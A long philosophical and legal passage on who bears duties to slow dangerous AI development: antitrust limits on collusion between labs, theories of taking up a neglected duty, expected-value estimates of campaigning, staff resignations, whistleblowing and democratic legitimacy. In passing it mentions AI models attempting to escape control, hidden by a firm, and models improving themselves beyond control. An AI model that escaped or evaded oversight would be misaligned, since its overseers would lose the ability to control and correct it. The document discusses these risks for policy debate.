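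In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden its members to compete on price, on the ground that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that a private group could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. An AI firm that defends a pact by saying that the race is too dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

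The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's essay. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They hope to represent subscribers across the country and claim that a joint slowdown would give customers less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they rely mainly on the public exchange of September 12. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several of the firms acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

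The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint, not to firms that slow down on their own. Their position is close to saying that each firm should do its duty whatever the others do. It leaves out the problem in the table, where two firms that slow down together achieve far more than one. Their legal claim also looks weak, because they must show an agreement, and the statement "Dario is right" does not commit anyone to a slower schedule.

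Conditional promises carry a legal risk even if nobody accepts them. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after an executive offered the company's only major rival a truce in a price war during a call with investors. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. An AI firm's offer to slow down if its rivals do has the same form, although its purpose is different.

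Amodei wants the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Altman is right about evaluators, testing and security, which each firm can adopt alone, but limits on the rate of progress need legal cover, as Amodei argues. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since shareholders would benefit from a slowdown that let every firm spend less on research while charging the same prices. A waiver that covered safety standards but not prices, and that let officials see what the firms had agreed, would address much of this concern.

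Firms could not safely rely on encouragement from the White House to protect them from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to hold up petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that tacit approval by officials gave them no immunity. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection to joint research, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial. A court would be more lenient towards firms that fund safety research together but set their development schedules separately.

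Antitrust law leaves rivals much freer to lobby together for a law. Under a doctrine the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, competitors who jointly petition the government generally do not break antitrust law, even if the statute they want would restrict competition. The heads of the four firms could therefore jointly ask Congress to impose the same waiting period on all of them, without agreeing among themselves to wait.

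## The view that citizens and employees must act when the state does not

Unlike the firms, a schoolteacher in Ohio who has never worked on AI does not create the danger. If she has a duty to do something about it, that duty most likely comes from premise 4, because the government has neglected its own. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether neglected duties pass to others in this way, mostly using examples about famine and drowning children.

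### Whether a neglected duty passes to others

In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) describes six drowning children and three swimmers. Each swimmer can save two children easily and three at most. If they divide the work fairly, each saves two and all six live. Suppose one swimmer, Ana, saves her two and then sees that the others, Smith and Jones, have not moved and don't intend to. Four children are still in the water, and she has time to save one more.

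Peter Singer would say that Ana must go back into the water a third time. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), he argued that people must prevent very bad things when they can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance. He considered the objection that nobody has to give more than £5 to famine relief, because £5 from every well-off person would be enough. He replied that the others are not giving, so anyone who gives more than £5 will prevent more suffering. Ana's third trip likewise saves a child, regardless of why the child is still in the water.

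Liam Murphy thinks Ana may stop rescuing children. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he treats helping others as a shared project, in which nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone took part. Ana's share was two children, and she has saved them. If she stays on the bank, four children will drown, but on Murphy's view the fault lies with Smith and Jones.

David Miller, a political theorist, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Taking up the slack?* (2013) he considers groups whose members could avert a harm together, where each knows their fair share but some shirk it. His examples include rescues, fishing quotas and greenhouse gas targets. Miller holds that the primary responsibility for the four remaining children stays with Smith and Jones, even though they ignore it, and does not pass to Ana. He is asking what others may justly force Ana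 to do, so he can still think it would be good of her to go back.

Several philosophers accept much of this complaint but still think Ana must save the third child. Anja Karnein argues that what Ana owes the child is separate from her relationship to Smith and Jones. The demand on her is unfair, and the other two remain responsible, but the child has done nothing to lose its claim to her help. Zofia Stemplowska defends the duty where someone is in dire need and the rescuer can help without unreasonable sacrifice. Finley adds that the unfairness comes from Smith and Jones, not from the moral principle that requires Ana to go back. They wrong both the children they abandon and Ana, who is left to do their work.

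These replies are more convincing than Murphy's rule, which would permit leaving a child to drown because of how two other adults behaved. They also explain why a citizen can resent having to spend her evenings on AI policy and still have a reason to do it. Legislators who neglect the risk remain at fault no matter how many volunteers step in.

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised the more practical worry that shirkers have less reason to help if they know conscientious people will make up the shortfall. Finley answers that even if Smith predicts that Ana will do more than her share, fairness still requires him to make two rescues, so he is not excused. This reply settles who is at fault, but it does not make Smith more likely to help.

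Cohen's worry matters when charities and companies do the state's job by testing models and setting limits, because legislators then have one less reason to pass a law. It hardly applies to citizens who press for a law, since their pressure gives legislators another reason to pass one.

### Duties that nobody can meet alone

Ana can do more than her share because she can save a third child by herself. Suppose instead that the six children are in a drifting boat, and it takes three adults pulling on the same rope to bring it in. If Smith and Jones refuse, Ana cannot move the boat, however hard she pulls.

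A citizen can write an AI bill, but she cannot enact it, inspect a data centre or fine a developer. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, so the state's duty to legislate cannot pass to her. At most she gains a different duty, to help get the legislature to act.

In "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970), Virginia Held imagined strangers on an underground train who watch one passenger kill another, although together they could easily stop him. Held thought the strangers could be responsible for doing nothing, because any reasonable person could see what they had to do. She argued that when the right action is less obvious, they can be responsible for failing to organise themselves into a group that could decide. People who fear AI are closer to that second situation. They disagree about whether to demand a kill switch, a licence or a ban, which makes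 it easy for legislators to ignore them.

Stephanie Collins made the duty to organise more precise in a 2013 paper on what she calls collectivization duties, which require each person to take steps towards forming a group that can do what no member can do alone. Ana would have to shout to Smith and Jones and hold out the rope, which she can do by herself even if they refuse to pull.

In *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, Collins asks what happens when a group causes harm although no member did anything seriously wrong. Her first example is the Air New Zealand jet that crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, killing 257 people. A Royal Commission found that the aircraft was on an incorrect flight path and blamed the airline's administrative procedures more than the people who made the mistake. Somebody should remedy such a harm, but no individual did enough wrong to have that duty. Collins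 calls this a collective duty gap.

She thinks the idea of taking up slack applies to only some of these gaps. An airline or a state is a group agent, which means it has its own procedure for making decisions. It can have a duty and divide the burden among its members, so one member can take on another's share. "Polluters" and "the affluent" have no such procedure and nobody has assigned them shares, so it is a mistake to say that one of them is doing another's. The same is true of "people worried about AI". A campaigner who works twice as hard as her neighbour is not doing his share, though her work may be very demanding.

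Collins fills the gaps by appealing to commitments people have made to one another to respond to harmful goals. She admits that this will not give everyone involved a duty and may not repair all the harm. Her proposal also concerns members of the group that did the damage, so it suits the staff of an AI firm better than the teacher in Ohio, whose duty would have to rest on some other connection to the problem.

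### The duty to get governments to act

Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, a view she called the social connection model. Her main example was the clothing industry, in which shoppers, retailers and factory owners each follow accepted rules while the people who sew the clothes work in terrible conditions. Young did not think the shoppers were to blame, and she thought accusing people mostly makes them defensive. She held that people can meet their shared responsibility only by acting with others, usually to change laws and institutions.

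Many ordinary people have a connection of this kind to AI risk because they pay for chatbots, own shares in AI firms through their pensions, or vote for the politicians who decide what the firms may do. People who do none of these have only a weak connection. Martha Nussbaum also pointed out a weakness in Young's model in her foreword to the book. If people never deserve blame for neglecting a forward-looking responsibility, it is unclear why they should take it seriously. The more natural view is that someone who has known for years that she ought to help, and could easily have done so, is eventually to blame for not helping.

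Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reached a similar conclusion about climate change in "It's Not My Fault" (2005), though he started from the claim that individual emissions do no harm. He imagined driving a car that burns a lot of petrol, for fun. He considered a series of moral principles and found none that made the drive wrong, because the climate would be the same without it. He concluded that governments have the duty to prevent dangerous warming and that an individual's main duty is to get them to do so, which can include campaigning for a law against such drives while still taking them.

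Sinnott-Armstrong argues that a single drive makes no difference to the climate. By the same reasoning, a citizen who cancels one chatbot subscription does almost nothing about AI risk, and she would do better to write to her senator. But the argument also casts doubt on that advice, because a single letter would seem to make no difference to the law.

### Whether one person's effort is worth anything

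The letter differs from the drive because it has a small chance of contributing to something very large. A law binds every developer in the country at once, whereas a cancelled subscription affects one customer's payments. Whether a small chance of a large effect is worth much depends on four assumptions:

- The citizen's effort raises the chance of a good AI law by 1 in 10 million. This is the average effect per person if a campaign by a million people raises that chance by ten percentage points.
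- The law would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.9%.
- The catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Future generations do not count.
- The law would cost no lives in other ways, such as by delaying medicines or moving dangerous work to a less careful country.

The expected number of lives saved is then:

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 × (1 ÷ 10,000,000) = 0.8

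The citizen will almost certainly change nothing, because she has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing the deaths of 8 billion people. But many people would think an effort worthwhile if it had an 80% chance of saving one stranger's life, and the two efforts save the same number of lives on average.

The chance that one vote will secure a good AI law depends heavily on the assumptions used to estimate it. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the winner were 10 percentage points more likely than the loser to secure a good AI law, one vote would have a 1 in 600 million chance of securing it.

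| What changes | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 |
| The catastrophe would kill 5 billion people | 0.5 |
| The law has a one-in-four chance of raising the risk by 0.1 points instead of lowering it | 0.4 |
| The law lowers the risk by only 0.01 points | 0.08 |
| The citizen only casts one vote | 0.013 |

The possibility that the law does harm is the most important of these. The other changes only reduce the benefit, but if the law were more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, campaigning for it would be worse than doing nothing. A citizen therefore has to know enough about a bill to think it would probably help. Some philosophers also reject any reasoning that multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous stakes.

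People who distrust the multiplication can still reject the excuse that one person makes no difference. Jones could offer a version of this excuse in the original rescue. Smith was never going to help, so if Jones had helped, he and Ana would each have needed to save three children. Ana saved three anyway, so Jones can say he added nothing to her burden. Finley answers with an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared votes to forces acting on an object. Each force in the direction of movement contributes to the movement, even if the object would have moved without it. On this view, Jones's inaction contributed to Ana's extra work, and a voter who helps elect a good legislature contributes to what it does, even if it would have been elected without her vote.

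Goldman's account shows that the citizen contributes to the result, but not how much of her time that contribution is worth. The calculation is better suited to that question, as long as she treats its inputs as rough guesses.

### How much anyone can be asked to do

If a little work saves 0.8 lives on average, more work should save more. Suppose the million campaigners each give 50 hours. If every hour were as useful as the first, a full-time campaigner working 2,000 hours a year would save 32 expected lives a year. The strong version of Singer's principle would then require the teacher to leave her job to campaign full time, which most people find too demanding.

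Murphy would protect her completely. The same campaign takes 50 million hours of work, and if all 250 million or so American adults joined in, each would owe only twelve minutes. But if most people do nothing, twelve minutes from each of the others would not get a law passed.

Stemplowska's limit of reasonable cost is a better guide, though she deliberately leaves open what counts as reasonable. That depends partly on how else a person could help. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that several thousand dollars given to the best health charities can save a life, and the evidence for this is much better than any for AI campaigns. Further campaigning also becomes less useful once a legislator has heard the argument many times. Someone who gives generously to malaria prevention instead has a good answer to the charge of neglecting AI.

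Young suggested that people's responsibilities vary with their power over the process, the privileges they get from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others. By those measures, the head of a professional society has to do more than most of its members, and an engineer whose shares have made her rich has to do more than the teacher. What people have to do also depends on how much they would sacrifice by acting and how likely they are to succeed.

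| Person | What others can fairly ask | What goes beyond duty |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Learn roughly where candidates stand, count AI among the issues that decide the vote, and write to a representative when a serious bill comes up | Treating AI as the only issue, or giving up most free time |
| Donor | Consider AI policy work when deciding where to give, and compare it honestly with other causes | Giving until the donor's own family suffers |
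| Expert | Give evidence when legislators ask, correct important mistakes in public, and say plainly how uncertain the answers are | Abandoning research for full-time campaigning |
| Insider | Raise dangers with managers, refuse to mislead officials or the public, refuse work they believe is gravely dangerous, and report hidden dangers to someone who can act | Accepting financial ruin when the disclosure is unlikely to change anything |

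All of these are lawful. Whether anyone may break the law to stop AI development is a harder question, and someone who thinks it is permissible can still deny that it is a duty. On this list, insiders have the most demanding duties because they know things that nobody else does and their work helps to create the risk.

### Why Coxon resigned

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He said on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives." Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

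*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought staff at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought staff at Anthropic had, but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble" and said that people inside one company should not be the ones to decide on it. He was optimistic about agreements between American labs, but thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

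He had relied for years on something like premise 2. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he had assumed governments would coordinate to slow development if that became necessary. A friend had tried to persuade him to leave pretraining, arguing that the work could be dangerous for the world, but he had stayed. Once he stopped expecting governments to step in, he no longer had that reason to continue.

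Coxon's evidence was more limited than the reaction to it suggested. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. He had worked there for only four months. But he had little to gain by exaggerating the power of Anthropic's models, since he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

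Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led an internal research infrastructure team, left a few weeks before Coxon and explained his reasons in November in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He argues that the company's good intentions are part of the problem. If its staff believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and almost any compromise can look justified. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing ahead as desirable. He does not accuse his former colleagues of bad faith, which makes his account harder to dismiss than a charge of greed.

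### The colleagues who stayed

Two senior Anthropic researchers agreed with much of what Coxon said and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him saying that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Common Dreams reported his view that both commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals keep developers building AI.

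Whether such a person should stay depends partly on the job. If a safety researcher leaves, the work that reduces the risk may slow, whereas a pretraining researcher's departure takes skill away from the work that increases it. Will DePue, a former colleague, said that Coxon was "building the brain" and that others then taught it how to behave. So Hubinger and Coxon could both have been right about whether to stay, even if they agreed exactly about the danger.

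The firm can usually replace a pretraining researcher who resigns, in which case her resignation changes little about the next model. George the chemist faced the same problem. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, however small their own contribution. This gives the researcher a reason to leave even if leaving makes no difference. Collins objects that a member of a large organisation has no real control or influence over most of the others, and that merely intending to do something with them is not enough to make her the author of what they do. This objection is strong for a cook in the company canteen but weaker for a researcher who understands what the model is for, expects it to be dangerous and improves it anyway.

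Safety staff can also leave their firm without giving up safety work. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An employee who thinks her firm is too dangerous to work for can often use the same skills somewhere that commercial pressure doesn't affect her findings.

If only the most worried people leave, the firm's remaining staff will on average be less cautious. But if nobody leaves, the public has to rely on managers to learn what the staff believe. Hubinger and Marks partly avoided this problem by replying to Coxon publicly while keeping their jobs and influence, which some employers would not have allowed.

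The effect of Coxon's resignation is hard to separate from that of other events that summer. Amodei called for a slowdown four days later, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) notes that Anthropic had made a similar call in June and that Altman had suggested in July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. The resignation probably affected the timing of the executives' calls and the size of their audience more than it changed their minds. It did not prompt Congress to act. The Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings planned for the following four months, according to an advocate quoted by Common Dreams.

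### Whistleblowing

Supporters and critics called Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejected the label. A whistleblower reveals wrongdoing or danger that an organisation is hiding. Coxon said he had disclosed no company secrets and had only repeated in public what researchers say in private.

Under a well-known test that the business ethicist Richard De George proposed in the 1980s, employees may blow the whistle if the danger is serious and they have told their superiors and then tried the other channels inside the firm. They must do so only if they also have documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will bring about the needed change. An engineer with test results showing that her firm has hidden a model's attempts to escape could pass this test, but someone who merely thinks the whole industry is moving too fast could not, although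 she would still be free to express that view.

Michael Davis objected in 1996 that De George's test excuses too many people, because whistleblowers can seldom prevent the harm. He based the duty on complicity instead, arguing that employees must speak out if they believe their work contributes to a serious wrong and will keep doing so unless they reveal what they know. His test suits AI firms better, since a researcher rarely knows in advance whether a disclosure will prevent harm.

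Speaker Johnson's complaint about missing information strengthens the case for both kinds of speech. If legislators are waiting for information, employees who have it can remove one reason for the delay. William Saunders testified to the US Senate after leaving OpenAI in 2024. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* reports that he compared AI to the *Titanic*, which needed lifeboats no matter how sure its builders were that it was safe.

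Employers can make speaking out expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company so that he could still criticise it. After public criticism, OpenAI released former employees from such agreements. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post critical of Anthropic, Anthropic also concealed non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and backed down only after the criticism of OpenAI. A firm that wants people to trust its self-restraint should not pay former staff to keep quiet about it.

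California's SB 53 now gives some insiders better protection. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the firm. The danger need not involve a breach of the law, so the protection extends to reports about dangerous work that is legal. But a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not count as someone who works on safety risks, and the protection does not cover posts on X.

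This gives insiders a reason to go to a public authority first. Officials can investigate without releasing details that would help an attacker or a rival. If officials ignore a credible report, the employee has a stronger case for going to the press, though she should still leave out anything dangerous to publish.

### Employees acting together

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, AI workers published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,171 signatories by July 29, and Nolan put the number at more than 1,300 in September. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anca Dragan, who oversees AI safety at Google.

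Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explained that the researchers wanted governments to have the means to slow development if AI began to improve itself faster than anyone could control. They did not ask for a pause. Their reason was the pressure not to slow down alone, which they described in words that the antitrust plaintiffs later cited against the firms.

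Signing such a statement is close to what Held and Collins would ask of people who cannot solve a problem separately. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped to create common knowledge. If each researcher privately favours coordination but thinks the others do not, nobody speaks up. Researchers can see from a public list of names that others agree.

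The request was modest, which helps to explain why so many executives could sign. It committed the firms to nothing and was addressed to a government that had shown little interest in meeting it. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* argued that the right time to ask was before companies had invested billions of dollars in a race, and that the signatories must have known the gesture was futile. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic endorsed the petition, while Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Signing could not be enough for the chief executives and chief scientists on the list, since they can also change what their own companies do.

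Ordinary employees have more power over their employers than over Congress. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it no longer trusted and had just dismissed, and he was back within days. These cases show that a firm cannot easily ignore a large part of its technical staff. But Google gave up only one contract, whereas slowing frontier research would affect an AI firm's main business. The cases also don't show that staff will use their power for caution, particularly when much of their wealth is in the company's shares.

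### Workers outside the AI firms

The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, look to a much larger movement, made up of people whose jobs AI threatens, to win a lasting international ban on dangerous AI research. They think fear of extinction will not produce one. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne had suggested that campaigners should use AI accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a small accident is easy to dismiss as a fault engineers can fix, a huge one may come too late, and there may be none in between.

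Mass unemployment is harder to explain away. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, trade unions could organise across borders and demand that governments freeze AI development, and small businesses might join them. The freeze would protect people from extinction even if most of its supporters only wanted to keep their jobs. Such a movement would also solve much of the problem of the lone citizen, since unions already have members, money and ways of making decisions.

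Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that the plan has an unattractive side. Workers will organise only if the shock is fast and painful, so in the short run campaigners might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. Rapid unemployment could also push voters towards authoritarian leaders, raise the risk of war and make more skilled people willing to misuse AI. They answer that slowing automation first would be hard and would probably not stop the research. They also note that businesses have adopted AI slowly so far, which leaves room to speed up adoption before society reaches a breaking point.

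Another objection is that dangerous models may arrive before the layoffs. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will not keep paying for better models unless the existing ones make money, which requires firms to use them. That was a reasonable expectation, but no mass unemployment preceded the Hugging Face attack.

The strategy also fits badly with the reasons for thinking that citizens have a duty to act. Ana must go back into the water because a child needs her help, but a campaigner who lets people lose their livelihoods so that they will be angry enough to support a ban is using some of the people she means to protect. She would probably also have to hide the plan, because, as Sterri and Skjelbred point out, workers have little reason to trust an ally who did nothing to prevent their losses. A union that demands both support for displaced workers and limits on dangerous AI could be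 honest with its members, though it might grow more slowly.

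## The view that only democratic institutions may decide

A campaigner who lets workers lose their jobs so that they will demand a ban is making a choice for them without their agreement. Decisions about the pace of AI affect far more people who have not agreed to them. An engineer who secretly disables a data centre because she thinks its models could kill everyone is deciding how much risk and how much medical progress billions of other people will get, and so is an executive who trains those models because he thinks they are safe enough.

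Some people conclude that only institutions that give people an equal say may decide for everyone how to deal with AI risk. On their view, private people and firms may argue about the risk, vote on it and go to court over it, but may not impose their own judgement of it on everyone else. Amodei has accepted much of this. When Anderson Cooper of CBS asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Fortune (2025). The technology critic Tristan Harris said that about six people are determining the future for eight billion "without their consent," according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026).

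### Disagreement and fair procedures

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has long argued that elected legislatures should settle deep disagreements. He aimed the argument at judges who strike down legislation, but much of it applies to anyone who would bypass a legislature. It starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics. Latham-Gambi's *The Circumstances of Politics* explains that these exist when people feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be. AI seems to fit this description, since a country cannot both require licences for frontier models and leave them unlicensed.

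Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, imagines a citizen who must live with a decision she thinks is wrong. She may be neither foolish nor selfish, and telling her the decision is right won't help, because that is what she disputes. She asks of the people who made it, "Why them? Why not me?", because she might still accept the decision if they made it fairly.

Legislators can tell a citizen who objects to their decision that they were elected in a vote where hers counted as much as anyone else's. If she then asks why the legislators who agreed with her did not get more weight, they can point out that majority voting favours neither outcome in advance and gives each opinion as much weight as it can have while every other opinion gets the same. Unelected judges have a harder time answering her, though a US Supreme Court justice at least owes the job to an elected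 president and elected senators. The head of an AI firm does not have even that indirect link to an election, and so has almost no answer to give her.

Experts know more than the public about how likely a model is to escape control, though even they disagree widely about it. But they have no special knowledge of how much risk people should accept in return for faster cures. A patient with a year to live may reasonably accept more than a healthy student would. This is a reply to the objection that the danger of AI is a factual matter, which experts should settle.

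Waldron limits his argument to societies where elections, the legislature and the courts work reasonably well, and where most people take individual rights seriously but disagree in good faith about what those rights are. He suggests that the United States may fall short. Where a condition fails, the argument no longer supports leaving decisions to the legislature, but it doesn't justify giving them to anyone else. Anyone who proposes a substitute must show that it would do better. Waldron allows that some matters may be too urgent to wait for a better legislature. He also mentions a suspicion that American legislators behave less responsibly because they know the courts will step in, much as Cohen feared that shirkers would leave the work to conscientious people.

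Majority rule also has limits. Waldron thinks the passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on which of them goes overboard, though they may vote on whether to draw straws. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, he adds that nobody may impose a decision on others merely because more people favour it. The majority must respect rights such as free speech and free association, without which its decisions have no claim to legitimacy.

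Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, takes Waldron to hold that political justification can go no further than justifying fair majority procedures. This position is hard to defend because people also disagree about which procedures are fair. Some Americans think the Senate is a fair way to make law, and others think it gives small states far too much power. If disagreement about AI means that nobody may simply act on their own view of it, the same seems to be true of disagreement about the Senate, and no neutral procedure is available to settle that disagreement.

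### Equality and its limits

Thomas Christiano, another political philosopher, gives a reason for obeying democracies that depends less on neutrality. He thinks justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally, but people disagree about what that involves. Each person also has an interest in having her own judgement count, partly because other people's judgements are biased towards what they know. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, concludes that a society must treat people as equals in a way they can all see, which he calls public equality. Giving everyone an equal say achieves this even when people cannot agree on which policy is fair.

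It follows that someone who ignores a democratic law because she finds it unjust claims a greater right than her fellow citizens to decide how they all live. Even if she is right about the law, she treats them as inferiors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives the example of people who refuse to pay taxes they consider unjust.

Christiano thinks an equal say is most clearly just where people have roughly equal stakes in the outcome. People's stakes in avoiding human extinction are about as equal as stakes can be. Their stakes in AI's benefits are less equal, since an investor can expect very different things from AI than a translator whose job it threatens.

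The principle that gives a democracy its authority also limits that authority. If a legislature knowingly violates core democratic or liberal rights, its decision has no authority, even if it only bars one innocent citizen from voting in one election. The legislature's authority is also weaker over a persistent minority, a group that almost never gets its way. But a law can be seriously unjust in other ways and still bind people. On this account, a statute that let AI firms take large risks with everyone's life would probably still have authority, because it would not single anyone out as an inferior, though a statute that confined dangerous experiments to the neighbourhoods of a despised minority would have none.

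Christiano does not assume that someone else should take over when a democracy abuses its power. If a majority might violate people's rights, he sees little reason to expect a smaller group to do better. This is a serious objection to relying on a few executives or saboteurs to protect the public from Congress.

### Developers and the people who would stop them

The democratic argument applies equally to activists and developers, though it is sometimes used only against activists. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would first decide whether to build AI that can replace people at all. Anthropic and a nonprofit once consulted roughly 1,000 Americans on how to revise the principles that guide Claude. Anthropic kept the power to decide what to do with their answers, and it did not ask whether it should build Claude's successors.

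*Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Townhall, 2026) replies that if people voted on every advance, progress would soon stop, because fear outweighs everything else. It argues that the public already has a say through the market, where entrepreneurs learn what people want. But a purchase shows only that the buyer wants the product, not that her neighbour accepts the danger. The article's stronger point is that the American founders filtered democracy through representatives. Waldron defends representatives too, and his argument does not call for a referendum on each invention.

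Developers have an advantage over saboteurs because they may be breaking no law, whereas saboteurs break property laws that a legislature passed. In a free society people may generally do what no law forbids, and opening a bakery requires no vote. Hansson's objection still applies to developers, however, because their risks, unlike a bakery's, do not fall mostly on customers who chose to deal with them.

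A company can refuse to take part in a government policy without deciding that policy for everyone. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company, as Ma (2026) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Anthropic defied officials of an elected government, but it did not set policy for the country, because those officials could buy from another company or ask Congress for a law. The democratic objection would have been much stronger if Anthropic had secretly altered models the government was already using.

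### The unilateralist's curse

Apart from who has the right to decide, there is a statistical reason to distrust people who act alone, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any one member can do something that affects everybody. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

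Suppose that ten people could each sabotage an AI project. Sabotage would in fact do more harm than good, but each person has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be right. Each therefore has a 90% chance of holding back, and the chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Although each person judges correctly nine times out of ten, the sabotage goes ahead about 65% of the time. The most mistaken member of the group decides for everyone, and larger groups do worse:

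| People who could act alone | Chance that at least one wrongly acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

The arithmetic is the same for ten firms that could each release a model that is too dangerous. If nine have held back, they may have seen something that the tenth firm's executive missed, though he may think they are timid.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which asks people in this position to become less willing to act alone. One of the three ways they suggest to follow it is to share evidence and reasoning, although this may not end the disagreement, and the evidence is sometimes too dangerous to share.

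They can also adjust their own estimates, as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks the item is worth because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most. A person should ask how good the act would probably be if she were the only one in favour. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, if only one person is able to act, she should go ahead whenever she estimates the act's value as above zero. If two people could act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four could, at least 1, which is the size of a typical error in the model.

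Finally, people can keep their opinions but let the group decide, by following existing laws or holding a vote. If the ten potential saboteurs voted and acted only if at least six were in favour, the chance that they would wrongly go ahead would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments on recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the next year.

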